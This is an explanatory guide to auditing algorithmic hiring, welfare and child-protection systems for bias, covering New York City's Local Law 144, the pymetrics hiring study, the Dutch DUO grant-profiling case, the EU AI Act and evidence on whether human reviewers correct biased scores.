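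Laws don't always give auditors the criteria they need. New York City's hiring law, for example, specifies little beyond a statistical test. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that mathematics alone can't capture the effects of bias, and it derives criteria for the law from both the legal text and its auditors' experience of testing systems and assessing their impact.

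An auditor's access often depends on a contract signed years earlier. Ragnedda and Ruiu recommend that public bodies' contracts with suppliers include a right to documentation, change logs, incident reports and independent testing. They also want auditors to check whether people can challenge a decision, reach an official who can change it and get a timely remedy. An auditor could test this by following a few real complaints from start to finish.

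### Who carries out the audit

Internal auditors work for the organisation that owns the system, as the fair lending teams do. They can see nearly everything, but their employer decides what happens to their findings.

Contracted auditors come from outside the organisation, but it pays them and usually controls what they see. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* is a published example. HackerRank sells coding tests for job applicants, and BABL AI audited the company's own testing of a tool that flags suspected cheating. The summary states that a lack of historical data limits its conclusions.

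Independent auditors, such as regulators, journalists and academics, aren't accountable to the system's owner. Many have no access to the system's internals, so they have to test it by sending it inputs and measuring the outputs. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, defines AI audits this way in an interview with Scheffler (2026), in *Opening AI's black box*.

To count as "independent" under New York City's rules, an auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must have no job with the employer or vendor and no financial interest in either. A firm that the vendor hires for the audit can still qualify. Readers of an audit report should therefore check who paid for the audit, who chose the data and whether the tool's owner could stop publication.

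### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City has required a yearly bias audit of certain automated tools for hiring and promotion. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines this as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that tests, at a minimum, for disparate impact. The details are in NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023):

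- If the tool selects or classifies people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio.
- If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.
- The auditor makes these calculations by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.
- The auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must give a reason and publish the group's numbers.
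- The auditor reports how many people belong to no known category.
- The employer publishes a summary before using the tool and tells candidates about the tool at least ten business days in advance.

Candidates must also learn how to ask for another selection process, but the rule doesn't oblige the employer to offer one.

The rule sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it may face a claim under discrimination law. The required calculations also don't cover age or disability. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the range of groups covered and the reliability of the data among the law's problems. They work for an auditing firm that built software to run the required tests.

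An impact ratio based on the median score can hide a large disparity. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. But the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, of whom 150 are men and 50 are women. The selection rates are 15% and 5%, which gives a ratio of 0.33. A recruiter could tell the auditor how far down the list the employer reads.

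The rule also leaves the auditor considerable freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rule doesn't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process it is part of. The auditor may also exclude some historical data, such as a particular period, if the summary discloses this.

### Whether employers comply

The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether it does any of these things. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider can't tell whether the other employers broke the law, used no such tool, or decided that their recruiters gave the score too little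 weight for the law to apply.

The city's own checks were weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review of the first two years of enforcement. The city department responsible had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

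The department also relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their test calls never reached it. Few rejected applicants could have complained anyway, because someone who sees only a rejection email can't know how a tool treated other people. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

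### When a pooled ratio hides a disparity

One audit may cover many jobs and even several employers. The example below has two jobs and two groups of applicants.

| | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 60 of 100 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Job B | 40 of 200 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Both jobs together | 100 of 300 (33%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 0.90 |

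US federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, a test known as the four-fifths rule. The ratio for each job is below 0.8, but the pooled ratio is well above it. Most of group Y applied for job A, which was easier to get, and this raised the group's overall selection rate. Pooling hides a gap here, whereas in the Berkeley admissions case it produced one that individual departments didn't have. If the employer had selected group Y at group X's rate in each job, it would have selected another 50 people from group Y.

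A low ratio can also arise by chance, so analysts divide the gap between the two selection rates by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance. A result of 1.96 or more counts as statistically significant. In job B, the gap is 10 percentage points and the standard error is about 4.6, which gives 2.2. The result for job A is 3.3, so neither gap is likely to be due to chance.

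Splitting the data too finely causes the opposite problem, because data on 12 applicants for a job can prove almost nothing. Someone who knows the work has to decide which vacancies are for the same job. A bank may advertise "analyst" posts in two departments that use different hiring criteria, and "associate" and "officer" posts that differ only in name.

### The Stanford study of hiring tools

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found the same masking in real data. They obtained records from pymetrics, a company whose software recommends applicants based on how they play online games. The records covered about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The software recommended about 58% of applicants for the average position, and employers were unlikely to consider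 the rest.

The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They tested a position for a given group only if enough applicants had stated their race. They also corrected for the number of tests, because some positions will look biased by chance when hundreds are tested.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
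|---|---|---|
| Selection rate across all positions (58.3% for white applicants) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

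Without the correction, 17.6% of the positions tested would have counted as having an adverse impact on black applicants. Even grouping positions by type of occupation hid the adverse impact in almost every group. The ratios for black and Asian applicants fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary for the public, gives 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but in the paper these are shares of applications, and the shares of applicants are higher. The summary's example of masking is a tool that favours black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs, so the two biases cancel out. A pooled ratio can also look fine when every job disadvantages the same group, as jobs A and B show.

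People with different degrees of independence had already examined this company's tools. Its own researchers, using pooled figures, had reported no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny. Outside researchers it funded had inspected seven models and found that the company constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues had an agreement that barred the company from editing, restricting or vetoing their work. All three accounts may be accurate, because the company's pooled figures agree with the new study's, and a model that passes in training can fail later if applicants differ from the people in the training data.

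New York's rule may steer auditors towards the weaker method. In one of its examples, a vendor gives the auditor data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues read the sample calculation as merging all the data, and recommend calculating a separate ratio for each position instead. Even without a change in the rule, an employer can ask the vendor for results on its own jobs, and it has good reason to do so. Bana told Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, that the legal exposure lies with the hiring firm rather than the vendor, though vendors may face it too. In a lawsuit against Workday, a large supplier of HR software, the judge has ruled that federal anti-discrimination law can treat the company as an employer.

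The study also found that the software rejected some applicants from every position they applied to, a harm that no audit of a single employer could detect. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten. Both rates were higher than they would have been if the decisions were independent. An earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to large US companies showed no such excess. One reason may be that applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so different employers judged them on the same performance. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

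The findings come from one vendor with an unusual method, and tools that read CVs may behave differently. About 62% of applicants didn't report belonging to one of the four racial groups studied, so the researchers think they undercounted the harm. They surely undercounted the applications affected, but the share of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower than they found. They also couldn't see whom employers hired or whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. In the US, adverse impact can start an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

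### Does the tool measure anything relevant to the job?

The calculations New York requires can't show whether a hiring tool is useful. A tool that chose applicants by tossing a coin would be useless, but its impact ratios would be close to 1.0. One of the rule's examples is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The auditor has to compare the groups' scores, but the rule doesn't require anyone to define culture fit or check whether people who have more of it do better work.

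That question needs people who know the job. An audit can approach it like this:

1. Experienced staff and their supervisors describe what the work involves and what separates good performance from poor.
2. An occupational psychologist compares the description with what the tool measures. Quick reactions may matter for a crane operator and hardly at all for an archivist.
3. An analyst checks whether people with higher scores did better after the employer hired them, using a measure of performance that the experts trust.

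The last step leaves out rejected applicants. Since supervisors' ratings may be biased, the reviewers should also look at completed work or safety records.

For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. The model learns to identify people who play the games like current staff. Whether those employees were good at the job depends on how they were picked, and a manager might know that HR chose them because they were available. If the firm had hired mostly one kind of person for years, resemblance to its staff would be a poor proxy for job performance, just as cost was a poor proxy for illness. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure validity, so their study doesn't show whether the games identified good workers.

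### The audit of Dutch student grants

Students in the Netherlands could get a grant for living away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a simple points system to choose whom to check for false claims. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, set out the formula:

score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

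The education factor was 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the next two, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. Younger students and those who lived closer to their parents got more points. The adjustment depended on the student's age at registration and on how long they had lived away from home. A score of 60 or more meant high risk.

Take two students aged 21, each living three kilometres from their parents, with no adjustment. Both start with 65 points. The student at the lowest vocational level scores 78 and counts as high risk, while the university student scores 52 and doesn't.

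The formula did not use ethnicity, and DUO did not record it. But in June 2023 journalists reported that more than 95% of students who appealed against DUO's decisions had a migration background. The education minister commissioned the accountancy firm PwC to investigate, and DUO commissioned Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit. Algorithm Audit was therefore a contracted auditor, although its reports went to parliament.

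At first the investigators had to rely on surnames and estimates, according to Ad Valvas, a university magazine in Amsterdam. The national statistics office then supplied grouped figures on the origins of more than 300,000 students. Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* compares the share of students with a non-European migration background at each stage of the process with their share among all grant recipients. The risk score was biased against them because they were more likely to be in vocational education and to live near their parents. Staff then made the bias worse when they picked students from the risk categories by hand. The agency found more false claims in this group mainly because it checked the group more, so its records seemed to confirm the profile. The appeal procedure showed no bias.

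PwC found that DUO staff carried out more checks in areas where relatively many immigrants lived, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). An audit of the formula alone would have missed this. People at the agency knew as early as 2010 that employees mainly chose vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name" for home visits, according to Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*.

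Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work for Algorithm Audit, later used the case to test software for organisations that hold no data on ethnicity. The software starts with everyone in one cluster and keeps splitting the cluster in which the chosen outcome, here a high-risk rating, varies most. It then uses records it has set aside to check that the differences are real. For 2014 it found three clusters among 214,599 students:

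| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
| Rated high risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Estimated to have a non-European migration background | 10% | 17% | 41% |

Cluster 3 consisted largely of vocational students who lived near their parents. The figures imply that about 35% of students with a non-European background were in it, compared with about 12% of other students.

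The software was less useful in this case than it appears. It sorted students by the same three facts that the formula used, so an official could have seen from the table of points who would score highly. The link with migration background came from the national statistics. The software should be more useful with a complex model that nobody can read, but someone still has to recognise who the people in a cluster are. In this case, a teacher at a vocational college might have recognised them immediately.

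Holstege and colleagues say that the software can't establish unlawful discrimination and that its results are a starting point for deliberation by human experts. Under EU law, a practice that puts one group at a disadvantage can be lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Preventing false claims is a legitimate aim. To judge the means, someone has to ask whether living near one's parents is good evidence of a false claim. A student adviser might know of families in cramped flats where an 18-year-old has good reason to move out but stay nearby.

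Algorithm Audit convened a deliberately diverse committee to advise on choosing welfare recipients for re-examination. The committee's advice, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, covers which variables are acceptable for profiling, how much officials should explain, and whether experts or an algorithm should draw up the profile. Statistics can show that a variable works as a proxy for ethnicity, and a committee of this kind can then consider whether there is a good enough reason to use it. The paper on DUO doesn't describe a panel that considered such questions.

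In 2024 the minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students. A court ruled that DUO could not use evidence it had obtained through a discriminatory process. The minister had already suspended DUO's use of the algorithm, and the agency was choosing students for home visits at random, as Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted* reports.

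A Dutch state commission later concluded that DUO had not looked hard enough for alternatives. The commission advised the government to give up data-driven profiling and check people at random, or check everyone, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. If a profile has any predictive value, random checks will probably find fewer false claims per visit than profiling. But DUO never evaluated its algorithm, PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) reports, so nobody knew how well it predicted false claims. Random checks would have produced the data to find out, because they show how common false claims are among students the profile does not select. DUO is now developing a new selection system, according to Delta's *Commission*.

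### What current rules and standards ask for

The European Union's AI Act treats systems for hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits as high-risk, with some exceptions. Three of its duties bear most directly on bias:

- **Data governance.** Developers must use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, look for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. Holstege and colleagues note that the Act allows the use of sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but that lawyers are unsure how this fits with EU privacy law.
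- **Human oversight.** Developers must design the system so that people can understand its limits, resist automation bias, and override or stop it. The organisation that uses it must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Whether such people actually catch errors is a separate question.
- **Impact assessment.** Public bodies and some private organisations must describe how they will use the system, whom it may affect, what could go wrong and how people can complain. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that the Act encourages them to involve affected groups only "where appropriate".

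These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Ragnedda and Ruiu reported that month that a political agreement had postponed them while officials complete standards and guidance. The European Commission had proposed 2 December 2027 as the latest date for uses such as hiring and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The binding date is the one in the amended Act. A hospital or welfare office that buys a system now will probably still be using it when the duties apply, so it makes sense for the contract to include the access an auditor will need.

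California is trying to regulate AI auditors. Belsky (2026) reports in *California creates independent AI auditors, but questions remain* that two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, are central to a move to create independent oversight of AI systems in workplaces. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and allowed the public to report misconduct by them. SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems. Bills can change a great deal before they become law, so employers should rely only on the final texts.

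Technical standards are mostly voluntary, but an organisation can adopt them as criteria for an audit. In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, which distinguishes bias that comes from institutions, from data and computation, and from human judgement. In its broader AI Risk Management Framework, NIST asks organisations to document a system's purpose, consult relevant outsiders and decide explicitly whether to go ahead. An auditor can ask to see that decision and find out whether anyone who knew the field took part.

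The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published a technical report on sources and measures of bias (ISO/IEC TR 24027) and a specification on treating unwanted bias in models that classify or predict (ISO/IEC TS 12791). Suppliers are most likely to mention their standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, because outside bodies can certify an organisation against it. The certificate covers how the organisation manages its AI systems, not how often a particular model misses self-employed households in debt. The city would still need its own limit of ten percentage points and someone to test the model against it.

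## Relying on professionals to correct biased recommendations

An organisation may use a model despite a known disparity because a professional makes the final decision and can correct the model's mistakes. The EU's human oversight requirement rests on the same hope. Whether professionals can correct the mistakes depends partly on their working conditions. A social worker who receives a risk score needs information the model lacks, such as what a neighbour said on the phone, and enough time to consider it. She needs the authority to override the score without fearing for her job. She also needs to learn how cases turned out so she can tell which of her corrections were right.

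### Why one case seldom reveals a bias

Suppose a welfare office receives 5,000 valid claims from each of two groups, A and B. A model wrongly advises staff to refuse 10% of group A's claims and 13% of group B's. The gap of three percentage points has a standard error of about 0.6, so an analyst with all the records can be almost certain it isn't due to chance. A caseworker who handles 50 claims from each group can expect to see about five mistakes in group A and six or seven in group B, but roughly one such caseworker in four will see more mistakes in group A.

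The files also don't show which mistakes came from the bias. The model wrongly refused 650 of group B's claims, and it would still have wrongly refused 500 if it had treated group B like group A. A caseworker can see that a refusal is wrong, but can't tell whether it is one of the extra 150.

A professional can help narrow the gap in error rates between groups without seeing it. If staff catch 40% of the mistakes in each group, 300 remain in group A and 390 in group B, so the gap falls from 3 percentage points to 1.8. To close it, they would have to catch 54% of the mistakes in group B while still catching 40% in group A, and they have no reason to check group B more closely until someone shows them the totals.

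Reviewers may also share the model's bias. AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025) reports on a session about two real systems in health care and welfare. Participants observed that developers had based both systems on the biased intuitions of the people who were supposed to check them.

### Workers who overrode wrong scores

The best evidence that professionals can correct a model comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls the county's hotline to report a concern about a child, a worker looks up the family's records and recommends whether to investigate. Since August 2016, the worker has also run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20. A supervisor decides whether to investigate. The first version of the tool predicted whether the child would be reported again or placed in foster care within two years. The highest scores for foster care placement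 triggered a "mandatory" investigation, which a supervisor could still cancel.

For more than a year, a software fault fed wrong values, often zeros, into the tool, so some families received the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study how workers respond to errors, because deliberately giving them wrong scores would have been unethical. They analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced and recalculated what the scores should have been.

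When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15 that was too low, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for other cases with scores in that range. Among the families they visited, investigators then opened a case for more than half of those with underestimated scores, but for only 15% of the others. Investigators don't see the score, so this difference is good evidence that the workers had noticed real risks.

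Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They did so noticeably only in the highest range, where they investigated 57% of the cases that the fault had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 66% of all cases marked that way. This matters for fairness because a biased tool may do harm mainly by overstating the risk in some families.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they could still see the correct values in the original records. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, an advantage that staff who start later may not have. But the errors came from a technical fault, not a bias against a group. If police have arrested a father more often because of where he lives, the same arrests appear in the worker's records and the model's data, so checking the records may not reveal the bias.

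### The racial gap with and without workers

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues asked what would have happened if the tool had decided alone, investigating every child with a score of 15 or more (*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, 2022). After the county supplied better data, they repeated all their calculations in an *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table gives the corrected shares of children investigated.

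| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The researchers observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021 to find out how workers had reached their decisions. The workers weighed the score against everything else in a report. One wanted to investigate a family with a middling score because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, truancy and bad teeth. She would not have investigated over just one or two of these. Another saw a score of 20 but recommended no investigation because the child was already in custody.

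Many workers thought the tool scored families who used public services too high, because county records don't show when a family pays for a private therapist. A worker quoted in GroupLens' summary of the study (2022) considered a ten-year-old prison sentence irrelevant to what was happening in the home today. Five caseworkers said they considered a family's race because people report black families too readily. Others said they ignored race, and one supervisor called the smaller racial gap "not the intention, just the outcome". Workers discussed difficult cases with each other, which may have evened out individual prejudices.

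### Why the smaller gap doesn't prove fairness

The county never planned to let the tool decide alone. The gap in the workers' decisions was only 0.7 points narrower than before the tool arrived, so they may have continued much as before. Under the hypothetical policy, the county would also have investigated about 59% of black and white children combined, while the workers investigated about 47%. If the county had investigated only the children the tool marked for mandatory investigation, the gap would have been 11.7 points, which is larger than the workers' gap but much smaller than 17.9.

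Frequent overrides also narrow a gap automatically, even if reviewers make them at random. Suppose reviewers drop a share *d* of the cases a model flags and add a share *a* of those it doesn't, at the same rates in both groups. Then:

gap after review = (1 − *d* − *a*) × the model's gap

In the original data, workers dropped about 33% of the children with high scores and added about 42% of the rest. Overriding the tool at those rates without regard to race would have reduced its 20-point gap to about 5 points. The workers' gap in that dataset was 9 points.

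Cheng and colleagues point out that workers dropped 22.3% of all reported black children and 17.6% of white children. But a much larger share of black children had high scores. Among children with high scores, workers dropped 31% of black children and 35% of white children. Among those with lower scores, they added about 45% of black children and 40% of white children. Black children may have had higher scores within each range, which could explain these differences. Even so, the figures don't show that workers gave black families the benefit of the doubt more often.

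The researchers acknowledge that a smaller gap could even be harmful if children in one group were in greater danger. They can't settle this with accuracy figures. In the original analysis, the tool was more accurate than the workers (51.0% compared with 46.5%), but with the corrected data it was slightly less accurate (48.4% compared with 50.4%). In both comparisons, a decision to investigate counted as correct if the child was soon reported again or later went into foster care. The workers objected to these measures because separated parents sometimes report each other out of spite, and only an agency that has become involved can remove a child. The interviews also took place at least three years after the decisions, so the workers' explanations may not describe what they did at the time.

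The newest study attributes more of the improvement to the tool. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) compared 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, from 2010 to 2019. The racial gap in investigations was 10.9 percentage points before the county introduced the tool and fell by 3.3 points afterwards. It fell most, by 6 points, among reports with scores of 18 or more, where workers had less discretion because an investigation is usually the default.

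Rittenhouse and colleagues also tried to compare black and white children at similar risk, using later foster care as a sign of danger at home. They estimate that the gap between these groups fell from roughly 9 or 10 points to 6 or 7. Their method assumes that nothing else affected black and white families' treatment differently at the same time. Two of the three researchers had co-written the 2017 report on the tool's development, so an independent replication would be valuable.

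*Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, provides some support. Giving workers a risk score reduced racial disparity in investigations of low-risk children. But according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, black children made up only about 4% of the children in that setting.

### Professionals who passed a model's bias on

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight in hiring and lending, with less encouraging results. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. As job applicants, they spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. As borrowers, they received money that tripled in value and decided how much to give back.

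The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" models predicted performance from age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, although income could still have acted as a proxy for either.

Then 1,411 HR and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. 460 of the professionals had no AI, 474 had a fair model and 477 had a generic one. The researchers told the group with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

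The professionals followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones. Without AI, they favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair models removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. With the generic models, the professionals favoured men over women and still discriminated against Italians.

The paper shows the size of these shifts only in charts, but it reports that when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This weak influence was still enough to reverse the direction of gender discrimination, though hardly any of the professionals could have noticed it in 12 decisions.

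Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the results to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a model, rather than to automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by following either model. Their own preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it, so the freedom to override a fair model also let them discriminate.

In the Commission's summary of the work, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, but under conditions that made biased recommendations hard to correct. The professionals saw only the six facts that the generic models used, so they had no extra information to help them correct a recommendation. Nobody told them how their choices had turned out, and their pay rewarded good predictions, not fairness. In later interviews, 13 of them asked for clearer guidance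 on when to override and said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of what was fair.

Other experiments have found people more willing to follow a biased model. In a University of Washington study, participants chose three of five job candidates using simulated AI advice, and their choices mirrored its bias, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

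Ben Green criticises laws that rely on human reviewers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. In a passage quoted by Cheng and colleagues, he writes that most research finds people "unable to provide reliable oversight of algorithms". He also argues that human discretion makes racial disparities worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe an example from bail decisions, in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. Judges have plenty of authority and can read the case file, but these don't guarantee fair corrections.

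The Allegheny results are an exception to Green's generalisation, but they don't refute his objection to the policies. A law can require a person to review each decision without anyone checking whether the review helps. Walter (2023) sensibly proposes relying on human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in that particular use. Practice alone may not make them better monitors. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

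### Warning reviewers about a model's bias

Reviewers might do better if they could see a model's likely bias while making each decision. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 Americans who had no expertise in parole. The participants decided whether to release fictional prisoners, based on altered COMPAS records with photographs added. Each participant worked under three conditions, in varying order: without AI, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias.

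The researchers measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between black and white prisoners, regardless of which group was judged more accurately. The average difference fell from 26.6 points without AI to 11.1 with the chart. They concluded that such charts make decisions fairer.

But participants made more decisions in some conditions than in others, and a difference measured this way shrinks as the number of decisions grows. Someone who judges four black and four white prisoners may get three right in one group and two in the other, a difference of 25 points, without any bias. The last row of the table gives the average difference expected from unbiased people who are right 60% of the time, which was about the participants' accuracy in every condition.

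| | No AI | AI | AI with chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average difference in accuracy by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Difference expected from chance alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

Chance could therefore explain the whole improvement on this measure. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and found no significant effect from the varying number of decisions, but the arithmetic suggests there is one. A new study should give every condition the same number of decisions.

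The share of parole refusals that were correct also rose, from 45% without AI to 63% with the chart. This rise is hard to interpret too, because the 45% is lower than expected. Half the prisoners had reoffended, so people who are right 60% of the time overall should be right in more than half of their refusals. The 45% may come from participants who refused parole to very few of their eight prisoners.

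The study also can't show how judges would respond to a real system. The researchers balanced the recommendations so that the AI was right only half the time, and they generated the bias charts with random numbers. Participants identified the amount of bias correctly 65% of the time and the group it harmed 60% of the time. They also found the version with the chart harder to use. A court that wants to try such warnings would have to test them with its own judges and a working model.

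### Checking the reviewers as well as the model

Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, urges agencies that look for fraud to examine how their staff use risk scores as well as how accurate the model is. A team can study how staff use the scores by comparing what staff would have decided alone, what the model recommends, and what staff decide after seeing the recommendation. Allegheny's caseworkers make their own recommendation before they run the tool, and an organisation that records this first recommendation can make the comparison with little extra work.

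Suppose the city tests its corrected debt model on 2,000 households, and debt counsellors later assess all of them. Of these, 200 self-employed households and 100 employees' households are in need. These invented figures show how many of those in need each method finds.

| | Self-employed | Employees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before seeing the score | 110 (55%) | 70 (70%) | 15 points |
| Model alone | 160 (80%) | 80 (80%) | None |
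| Staff after seeing the score | 132 (66%) | 75 (75%) | 9 points |

The staff's overrides have partly restored the gap, which an audit of the model alone would not find. Staff removed 20% of the flagged households in each group, 40 of the 200 self-employed households and 25 of the 125 employees' households. Of those removed, 28 of the 40 self-employed households needed help, compared with 5 of the 25 employees' households. A log that counted only overrides would not show this difference. The log should record each household's group, the first opinion, the score, the final decision, the reason for any override and, later, the outcome.

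The reasons staff wrote down help show whether the staff or the data need correcting. For 19 of the 28 self-employed households, staff had written that the family had recovered from bad months before. A counsellor can go through these cases with the staff and explain which signs they missed. The staff were right about 20 of the employees' households, and 12 of those had just changed banks, which made their rent look late. That pattern should go to the developers, who can correct the data so that staff don't have to catch the same error each time.

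Once the trial is over, the city will know less about the households it doesn't visit. Allegheny's hotline workers had the same problem, because they did not learn what happened to families after making a recommendation. Each month, the city could have a counsellor assess random samples of the households that staff removed and those they kept, without seeing the scores or the staff's decisions. The city should then tell staff the results, including which cases they got right.

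The team can also plant known errors, imitating the Allegheny software fault without putting anyone at risk. It takes closed cases with well-established outcomes, raises some of their scores and lowers others, and mixes the cases into a practice queue. Staff should know that the tests happen, but not which cases are tests. The team then counts how many errors staff catch in each group and in each direction. With 20 planted errors per group, catching 12 in one and 8 in the other could easily be due to chance, so the city should combine several rounds before drawing conclusions. These tests show whether staff notice a wrong score, but they won't reveal a bias in the records if the staff have the same bias.

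If staff keep removing self-employed households that need help, the city could require a second signature before anyone takes a high-scoring household off the list. That would make it harder to remove households wrongly, but also harder to correct the model's mistakes. The city would need to track both effects and drop the rule if the harm from extra unwelcome visits outweighed the benefit to the extra families it helped.

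## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for welfare checks

In a single project between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam went through most of the steps described so far. The city built a model called Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch) to select welfare applications for investigation. It consulted claimants, chose a fairness measure, corrected a bias and tried the model on real applicants before abandoning the project. It also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few authorities do before handing their work to a model.

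The figures come mainly from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which describes the methods of its joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the fullest account of the people involved. The city's own account is Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024).

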